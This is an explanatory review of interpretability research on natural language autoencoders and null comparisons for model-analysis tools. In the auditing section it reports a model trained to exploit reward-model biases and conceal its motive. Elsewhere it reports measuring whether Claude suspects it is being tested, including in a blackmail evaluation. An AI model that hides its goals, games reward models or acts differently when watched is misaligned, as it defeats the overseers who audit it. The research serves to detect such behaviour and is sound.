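Researchers measure the quality of the reconstructions with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average of the activations in the test set. The denominator is the error from ignoring the descriptions and always guessing this average. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the descriptions did not help.

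Suppose there are only two activations, (2, 6) and (6, 2). Their average is (4, 4). Guessing the average is off by 2 in each position, so the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8 for each activation. If the reconstructor produces (3, 5) and (5, 3), it is off by 1 in each position, so the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 for each. The FVE is then 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

These reconstructions lie exactly halfway between the average and the true activations. An FVE of 0.75 sounds closer to perfect than it is because the formula squares the errors. The typical error is still about half as large as it would be with no description.

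The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After the second phase, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the recipe on three open models from different developers and reached about 0.75 (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026), so the result does not depend on Anthropic's models or staff.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions had become more useful to a different model. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only the descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about the original texts. It correctly answered 77.5% to 84.2% of the questions about topic, grammar and similar properties, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

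These scores could come from a rough idea of the topic, so Lek and colleagues added a harder comparison between closely related texts. For example, the descriptions of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" should lead to different answers about who lent the book. The researchers took the probability the reader gave the right answer when it had the right description, and divided it by the probability when it had the description of a closely related text. After the warm start, the typical ratio was between about 2 and 3, depending on the model. Within a few hundred training steps of the second phase, it had risen to between 3 and 11. The descriptions had become more specific, and this helped a reader that had no part in the training, although the share of unsupported claims in them also rose.

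A separate reader matters because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together and could develop a private code. A description might then allow an excellent reconstruction even if its plain English meaning were uninformative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning.

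Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached the same conclusion about one released NLA. Rewording a description moved the reconstructed activation only 2.1% of the way to the one reconstructed from a different activation's description. The reconstructor also matched activations to their own descriptions over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It did far worse when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false.

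### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed that information to test whether the model uses it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

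The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ from the rabbit description to the mouse one. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break and let it continue:

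*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is better evidence than a high FVE, because editing the English text had a predictable effect on what the model wrote. But the push was large, half as long as the activation itself, and a gentler test failed. When the researchers replaced the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may therefore have been reading the wrong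 layer.

The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely regardless of what the model had been planning. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it nearly always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, without mentioning odd numbers, and applied the resulting push. This made odd answers much more common, and increased them more than a push in a random direction did.

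Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading. They accept that the activation influences the choice, but think it might represent the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief. The experiment cannot show which is right, because a representation of any of these would respond to the push in the same way. How often the model gave even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

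### Tracing replies in the wrong language to bad training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model suspected the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user wrote "vodka", the first word that might have hinted at it. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

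Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The descriptions named the language of the model's eventual reply well before the reply, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This count is a useful check because an NLA that named foreign languages indiscriminately would have mentioned the others more often.

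The early mentions led the researchers to a more specific hypothesis. If someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The NLA had led them to something they could confirm without it, and it is hard to see how a merely plausible description would have done that. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour. This case study was also chosen, so it provides little evidence of how often such leads turn out to be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then checking these by other means.

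### An audit with a known answer

The auditing experiment measured success over repeated attempts. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why.

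An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target and wrote a report. It succeeded only if it discovered the common cause of the target's oddities, which was that the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder.

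In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then read NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the oddities.

The improvement is large, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time when they could not see the training data. They also did not find significantly more of the individual oddities. When agents could search the first set of training documents, which included the fictional paper, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA was most useful when the agent had no documents that revealed the answer.

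Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that an earlier set of grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. The change may well have been fair, but it favours the kind of evidence that an NLA provides. Two of the researchers also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with them, so agreement on those 22 does not show how accurate the grader was on the rest.

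The NLA also had the advantage that both of its parts began as copies of the target, which had already learned about the fictional paper, though the NLA's own training text did not include it. When a description named the Oxford study, the verbaliser might have been drawing on its own memory as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the target has the same memory, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the target was representing at that moment.

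The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the position used for the main Claude NLAs, mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

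## The view that a finding needs a comparison in which nothing is there to find

Suppose a judge reports that a model suspected it was being tested in 60% of evaluation transcripts. If the judge reports the same suspicion in 2% of ordinary conversations, the finding is worth taking seriously. If it does so in 58% of them, it reports suspicion almost regardless of what it reads. Its supporting quotations and explanations for the 60% could look equally convincing in both cases.

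Researchers who insist on null comparisons think every kind of model analyst can report patterns that are not there. A tool that always reports a pattern will seem accurate to people who test it only on data that contain patterns. Models that compare sets of texts are especially at risk, because their instructions tend to presuppose a difference. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope and colleagues tell a model to "carefully describe the differences" between two sets of texts, without mentioning that there might be none. A model that follows this instruction will describe a difference even when both sets come from the same source.

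In a standard cautionary tale from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A common method of analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the photographs, because the method tested each small region separately and some passed by chance. The study's message was that anyone who runs many tests has to adjust for their number. According to *Go Figure* (2025), which reports the same effect in a second dead salmon, people often cite the study as proof of a broader claim, that brain scans are unreliable.

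*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to research on models' internals, where several methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It also warns people who judge explanations by their usefulness that a tool can do well on a usefulness benchmark by chance.

### Four kinds of null comparison

The most direct check on an analyst model that compares two models is to have one model answer every prompt twice and present the answers as if they came from two models. Any difference the analyst reports must then come from random variation in the answers or from its tendency to find something. The number of differences it reports is the number to expect when the models are identical.

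Shuffling the labels uses the data that researchers already have. For each prompt, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "model A" and "model B", so that each group ends up with a mixture of both models' answers. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the step that proposes hypotheses, and see whether the result is as strong as the original. If this happens in *k* of *B* shuffles, the *p*-value, which is the probability of such a strong result by chance, is

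*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that twenty shuffles are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because 1/21 is about 0.048. Pope and colleagues report a cost of roughly $0.09 per hypothesis, so twenty shuffles of an analysis with 135 hypotheses would cost about $240. Shuffling rules out a chance association between the labels and the text. It doesn't show what causes the association, so the misleading link between error logs and failed runs in the earlier example would still pass the test.

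To test for false reports of a trait such as deception, researchers can run the analyst on transcripts that should lack it. This catches an analyst that reports the trait everywhere. It can also catch an analyst that reacts to something that merely accompanies the trait, but only if the two sets of transcripts are otherwise similar. If an analyst finds deception in transcripts of agents playing poker, honest conversations about poker are a better control than honest conversations about cooking.

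The remaining comparison is to form hypotheses on one part of the data and test them on another. This doesn't need a population without the pattern, because the results are compared with guessing. Someone who uses a false description to tell which of two models wrote an answer should be right about half the time. Testing on held-out data rules out patterns that existed only in the sample the analyst read. Pope and colleagues keep all answers to a given prompt on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test could include near-copies of answers the analyst had already seen.

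### Two hundred differences that do not exist

Suppose an analyst compares two samples from one model and proposes 200 differences, none of them real. Researchers then test each difference on new answers at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing. About 10 will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. A report of ten statistically significant differences, each with quotations, would look solid.

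Testing on the answers that the analyst has already read is much worse. Suppose it considered 5,000 unrelated traits and proposed the 200 with the largest gaps between the samples. By chance alone, 5% of traits pass a 5% test. The 200 are the top 4%, so they will all pass, which shows only that the analyst chose large gaps.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each difference then has to reach a *p*-value of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the chance of even one false pass on new data is about 5%. This is so strict that it also rejects many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

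*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i*/*m*) × *q*

It then accepts the *i* differences with the smallest *p*-values. If the tests are independent and *q* is 0.05, the false discovery rate is at most 5%. The threshold loosens when many differences are real. For example, if 40 of the 200 pass, the largest of their *p*-values can be as high as 0.01.

| Data used to test the 200 false differences | Correction | Number that typically pass |
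|---|---|---|
| Answers the analyst has read | None | 200 |
| Answers the analyst has read | Benjamini–Hochberg | 200 |
| Answers the analyst has read | Bonferroni | 1 |
| New answers | None | 10 |
| New answers | Benjamini–Hochberg | 0 |
| New answers | Bonferroni | 0 |

Benjamini–Hochberg fails on the old answers. All 200 *p*-values are already below 0.05, so it accepts every difference. It corrects for the 200 differences the analyst proposed, but not for the 4,800 traits the analyst considered and dropped. When the analyst is a language model, nobody can count the dropped traits, so a correction can't replace new data.

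Pope and colleagues use both safeguards. GPT-5 proposes the differences, and a cheaper model scores how well new answers fit each description, without being told which model wrote them. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the results. The closest they came to a comparison with nothing to find was between Llama 2 7B and a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, GPT-5 described 135 differences, and none passed the corrected test in any of three runs. Without the correction, about seven would have passed by chance. On unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, about 10 of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate completions.

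The 135 failures don't prove that the two models behave identically on those prompts, since a small difference would also have failed. The successes depended partly on which model did the scoring. Averaged over three sets of prompts, 3.3 differences passed with the original scorer, but fewer than one passed with either of two other scorers.

### Planting a pattern to see whether the analyst finds it

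Because an analyst that never reported anything would pass every null comparison, researchers also plant a known pattern and check whether the analyst finds it. Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring wealth, and compared its answers with those it gave without the instruction. They left out the prompts about the persona itself. In every run, at least one of the other 35 groups of prompts led to a validated description that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

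The average covers a wide range, from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to. Counting a single match among as many as 35 descriptions as a success is also generous, because an auditor who didn't already know the persona would have to pick out the right one.

Rare patterns are harder to find. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, added 10 texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. They asked a language model to list correlations in the collection, and repeated this with the texts in ten different orders. The model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even with the randomness of its output set to the minimum. Counting how often pairs of sparse autoencoder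 features occurred together did recover them. It is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is absent if a language model fails to find it in a single run.

### Comparing models through their answers

Jiang and colleagues also use sparse autoencoders to compare two models. Llama 3.3 70B processes both models' answers, and the autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features are active in each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash turns the features whose frequencies differ most into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checks every answer for each hypothesised trait.

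The researchers first tried the method on texts with known differences. A score of 1 means a feature's label matches the true difference, and 0.5 means it is related. The top five features scored 0.75 on average for film genres and 0.80 for tones of voice. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

When there was no known answer, Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found the trait over 1 percentage point more often in the predicted model's answers. That is a low bar for a common trait. If two identical models each gave 1,000 answers and showed the trait 20% of the time, chance would produce a gap of more than one point in the predicted direction about 29% of the time, even on new answers. The judge also used the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses. Some gaps are far too large for these problems to matter.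 For example, Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than any of nine other models.

Another of their comparisons shows why the choice of control matters. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash programming problems with the message "You are being evaluated", and compared its answers with those it gave without a message. Structured thinking became 19 points more common. When the message instead said that the model was "being deployed in production", breaking problems into steps became 18 points more common. The first change may therefore have come from adding a message at all, rather than from the model trying harder during a test.

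Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) adapted this method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* and added a held-out test. They also built a rival method without an autoencoder. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. They kept a group only if one model accounted for at least 65% of its differences. This filter works poorly for small groups. If the models were identical, a group of ten independent differences would pass 34% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a group of 100.

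Both methods formed their hypotheses using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each of 500 new prompts, a judge saw a hypothesis and both models' answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis was meant to describe. It chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. A hypothesis's accuracy is the share of chosen answers that came from the predicted model, and its frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer.

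Reporting how often a trait applies separately from how often it points to the right model is better than giving a single score for the size of a gap. A trait that applies to 50 of 500 prompts and always points to the right model has a gap of 10 percentage points. So does a trait that applies to all 500 and points to the right model 275 times. Chance would almost never produce the first result, but it would produce one at least as good as the second about 1.4% of the time. With 40 hypotheses, the second result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

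Average accuracy was above 87% for two models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of examples. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was 72.3% with the autoencoder and 63.4% without it. Guessing would give about 50%, so some of the Gemini hypotheses were probably little better than chance. Kempf and colleagues confirmed others by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's, and the share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These counts are better evidence than the accuracy scores because they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

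The study also contained a planted pattern, which both methods missed. One of the fine-tuned models had learned to assume that its user was a woman. It did so when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity. Even on those, it made the assumption in fewer than 7% of its answers, and the difference from the original model was not statistically significant. The problem was the prompts, which didn't produce a difference for either method to find.

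Kempf and colleagues report no comparison of a model with itself, so it is unclear how many hypotheses their methods would produce if there were no difference, and how accurate those hypotheses would appear. Such a comparison would be most useful for interpreting the Gemini results. The model that judged the hypotheses had also helped write them, so it may have repeated some of its own misreadings.

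A held-out test also has a limit that more data will not remove. Pope and colleagues caution that a description can pass without every clause being true. If it calls one model "briefer and more evasive", a judge could identify that model's answers by length alone, and the claim about evasiveness would pass without support.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Comparing answers cannot reveal a suspicion that a model never expresses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. A grader judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation, and they flagged the transcript if at least one did.

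The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but the flagging rule turns a small error rate per description into a large one per transcript. If the grader wrongly accepted 3% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, the method would flag 78% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Agreement with people could not show whether the method was usable, because that depended on an error rate too small to measure with 186 descriptions.

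The null comparison measured the combined error directly. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. Rates were also low in ordinary user conversations and in conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The latter are the hardest control because they look most like safety tests.

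Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the 4% as an approximate noise floor and ran the method on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, including seven on which the model never said that it suspected a test. But the control had only 50 transcripts, so the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with just over 5% of its transcripts flagged therefore doesn't clearly differ from the control.

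Evaluations also differ from ordinary conversations in other ways, such as their multiple-choice questions, so the researchers added two other manipulations. Each of the three should change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested, in a predicted direction.

The researchers also altered the model's activations. They recorded how the activations changed when a prompt stated that the model was being tested, then added or subtracted that change while the model worked on six evaluations. Adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six, and subtracting it lowered the share. Much like a planted pattern, this shows that the NLA can report the idea of a test when researchers insert it, but not that the model had the idea beforehand.

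In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, it turned an exam question about identifying a chemical compound into a request from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven. Several of the changes were small enough to be noise, and evaluations that started near zero had little room to fall. This is still the most informative of the three tests, because it keeps the task the same and removes much of what makes it look like an exam.

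Contrary to expectation, the model mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it in an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so most of them were far from the remark. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to it did not mention a test, so the method missed a known case. The researchers accept that the measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

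### What a clean null leaves open

Critics can object that it is often impossible to build a comparison in which there is truly nothing to find. Two samples from the same model have no systematic difference, but nobody can be sure that a model never suspects a test in an ordinary conversation, because some real requests are strange enough to look like tests. The model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter did not provide such a comparison either, since its training had changed it.

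A positive finding can also be wrong even if the comparison turns up nothing. A model that checks for deception might flag nothing in ordinary conversations and still mistake sarcasm for deception in the transcripts under study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that passing such a comparison is "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well.

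Supporters can reply that an imperfect null comparison is still informative if its faults make the test harder to pass. If some ordinary conversations contain real suspicion, the measured rate of false alarms is too high, and a finding that still stands out is more credible. A null comparison can also discredit a finding, even if it can't prove one. If a comparer reports as many differences between a model and itself as between two models, its count of differences is not evidence that the two models differ, even if each reported difference reads well.

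Additional comparisons can rule out other explanations, and AI researchers are in a better position to run them than most scientists. They can copy a model, alter one part of it and run it again on the same input, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a brain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from this demand. In such work, researchers look for hypotheses to test later, as Anthropic did when NLA descriptions led it to its faulty training data.

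## Does a high score show that an explanation of a model's internals is true?

Judging explanations by what they predict works only if false explanations score badly. By 2026, researchers had tested this with three null comparisons. They scored explanations of a network that had learned nothing, answers from a model that never saw the activations, and descriptions that began as deliberate falsehoods. Each time, some of the scores came close to those of the explanations being tested.

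Doubts about high scores date back to at least 2023, when Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others, and looked for exceptions of both kinds. They also changed the neurons' activations to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations were often wrong about when a neuron was active, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

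### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Explanations of features in a network with random weights ought to score much worse than explanations of features in a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared the two. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from five versions of the models:

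- the trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn so that each block of weights kept its original mean and variance
- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared

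In the control, the network receives a different input each time the word "stop" occurs, so no explanation in terms of words should work. The control shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether an explanation picks out the right words. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

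For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection gave similar results, as did measures of how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations. The smallest models showed a clearer gap between trained and randomised versions, as other researchers had found earlier in a single-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is worrying because the models people most want to understand are far larger than any of these.

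Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network can look so interpretable. One is that text is already sparse, since any one sentence involves only a few of the many things that language can be about. Suppose the input to a layer is a weighted sum of directions, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, in which nearly every *f* is zero. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the output is

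*f*₁(*Wd*₁) + *f*₂(*Wd*₂) + …

The *f*s stay the same when the directions change, so an autoencoder can still find components that are active on the same words as before. Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplication, but in a small simulation the structure survived those too. The other possible reason is that random networks create sparsity themselves. When the researchers fed structureless random numbers into a small random network, its output also looked fairly sparse. They leave open which effect matters more.

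Many of the high-scoring explanations of random networks may well be true. If a feature is active on "stop" and nothing else, "the word 'stop'" describes it correctly, even though the network has never learned anything about stopping. The mistake is to infer that training gave the model a concept because an explanation predicts when a feature is active. People who read a list of well-scored features usually want to draw that conclusion.

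A different measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. The researchers call this measure preliminary, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They tested one family of models with one explainer. They recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model, which would show how much of a score is due to training.

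### Answers from a model that never saw the activations

Some explainers read activations instead of snippets of text. They are language models with knowledge of their own, so they can sound right about another model's internals without having learned anything from them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that came before NLAs. Both pass activations from a target model to an explainer, often a second copy of the same model, and ask it a question. Patchscopes does this with the activation of a single token and no special training. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) uses the activations of every token and first trains the explainer to answer questions about them.

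Earlier studies tested these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the original text and the question but not the activations. On average over six kinds of question, with Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT answered 64% correctly, Patchscopes 38% and the baseline 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. The explainers' good scores were therefore not evidence that they had extracted any information from the activations that wasn't already available from the text.

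The researchers then built a test in which the source of the knowledge would show. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. The explainer had not seen these biographies. There were three versions:

- In the first, the attributes fitted the names, so someone could guess many of them from stereotypes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and the baseline 36%.
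- In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The explainers' answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had actually learned.
- In the third, both the people and the attributes were made up. Neither method got a single answer right, although a separate check showed that the target had learned the facts.

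Suppose a target model has learned that a man called Giovanni comes from Norway. An explainer that outputs "Italy" is drawing on its own associations, not on what the target has learned. On the first version of the test, that explainer would have appeared to be reading the target's internals.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained the explainer, but not the target, on the made-up facts. Accuracy should have been zero, because the target had not learned the facts. LIT got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even those must have come from the explainer.

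These results do not show that the target's activations held the facts in a form any method could have read. A simple classifier trained to extract such facts from activations scored only 18% to 38%, about the same as LIT. The models were also small, and NLAs work differently, since nobody asks them a leading question. But a leak from an NLA's verbaliser would be even harder to detect, because the verbaliser shares nearly all its target's knowledge.

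### How many of an NLA's claims are true

Nobody can check an NLA's claims about a model's beliefs, but its descriptions also include claims about the text the model was reading. To check these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by specificity.

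According to figures quoted in a later replication, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity such as a person, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually close to correct. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

To find signs that a claim was true, the researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions for the other nine. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the same verbaliser produced all ten descriptions from very similar activations, so a systematic error could also recur.

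The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims. These differences held only on average, and they consider the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows what such a test can miss by measuring separately whether the reconstruction depends on a claim and whether the claim is true. All four combinations are possible. A false claim that the reconstruction depends on is a problem because deleting it makes the score worse, which makes the claim look trustworthy.

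Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models, and these NLAs often make specific claims that are wrong. Lek and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash check every claim against the source text. They also had the same model answer questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties using only the descriptions.

| Model that the NLA describes | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
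|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were useful but mostly false. The standard behind the second column of figures is a little strict, because it counts a claim as unsupported unless the text stated or implied it. A correct NLA report of what the model expected to come next could therefore count as unsupported.

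It is unclear whether training makes false claims more or less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected them to become rarer, since deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, but the rate stayed roughly flat. The three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained produced more unsupported claims as their reconstructions improved. The models differ in size and developer, and no experiment has yet shown why the results differ.

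### How false text can rebuild an activation

The reward for an NLA measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. It favours true descriptions only if they happen to be easier to turn back into the original activation. Suppose a hypothetical verbaliser calls every recipe a contract, every contract an obituary and every obituary a recipe. Because the word "contract" always comes with a recipe's activation, the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from it. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) could reach 1 even though every description is false.

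Anthropic's rewording and translation tests would not expose the problem, because the false meaning survives both changes. Testing the descriptions on an outside reader would expose it, because a reader who relied on them would mistake recipes for contracts. The real NLAs pass this test for broad properties of the text, so they are far better than this one.

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5 7B tested how serious the problem is in practice. The researchers gave one NLA the usual warm start, using Claude's honest guesses. For a second NLA, they told Claude to work out the same features but then write something related and entirely false. After the warm start, the NLA trained on honest guesses had an FVE of 0.61, while the one trained on false text had an FVE of 0.33. After the second phase of training, their scores were almost equal.

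| Claude's guesses in the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text. The honest NLA made about eleven times as many true claims as the other, but their FVE scores differed only slightly.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a text about greyhound racing breaks off after the words "at the track".

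1. The verbaliser writes that the text is a history of wolfhound breeding in Ireland and ends with "at the track". The breed, the country and the subject are all wrong.
2. The reconstructor uses the quoted ending to recover the part of the activation that represents the latest words, which is a large part.
3. It uses "wolfhound" to recover roughly what the activation says about dogs. During training, it has seen that this verbaliser's details are unreliable but related to the truth, and its estimate reflects that.
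4. The estimate lands close to the real activation, so the verbaliser gets a good reward and becomes more likely to write similar descriptions.

The replication supports the second step. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. An example from Lek and colleagues shows the related falsehoods in the third step. The text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correct that the text was revealing someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

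Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another run, the researchers ended every guess in the warm start with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It was the same in every description, so it took up space without carrying any information about the activation. Training may not remove a false detail that varies with the text, because such a detail helps the reconstructor.

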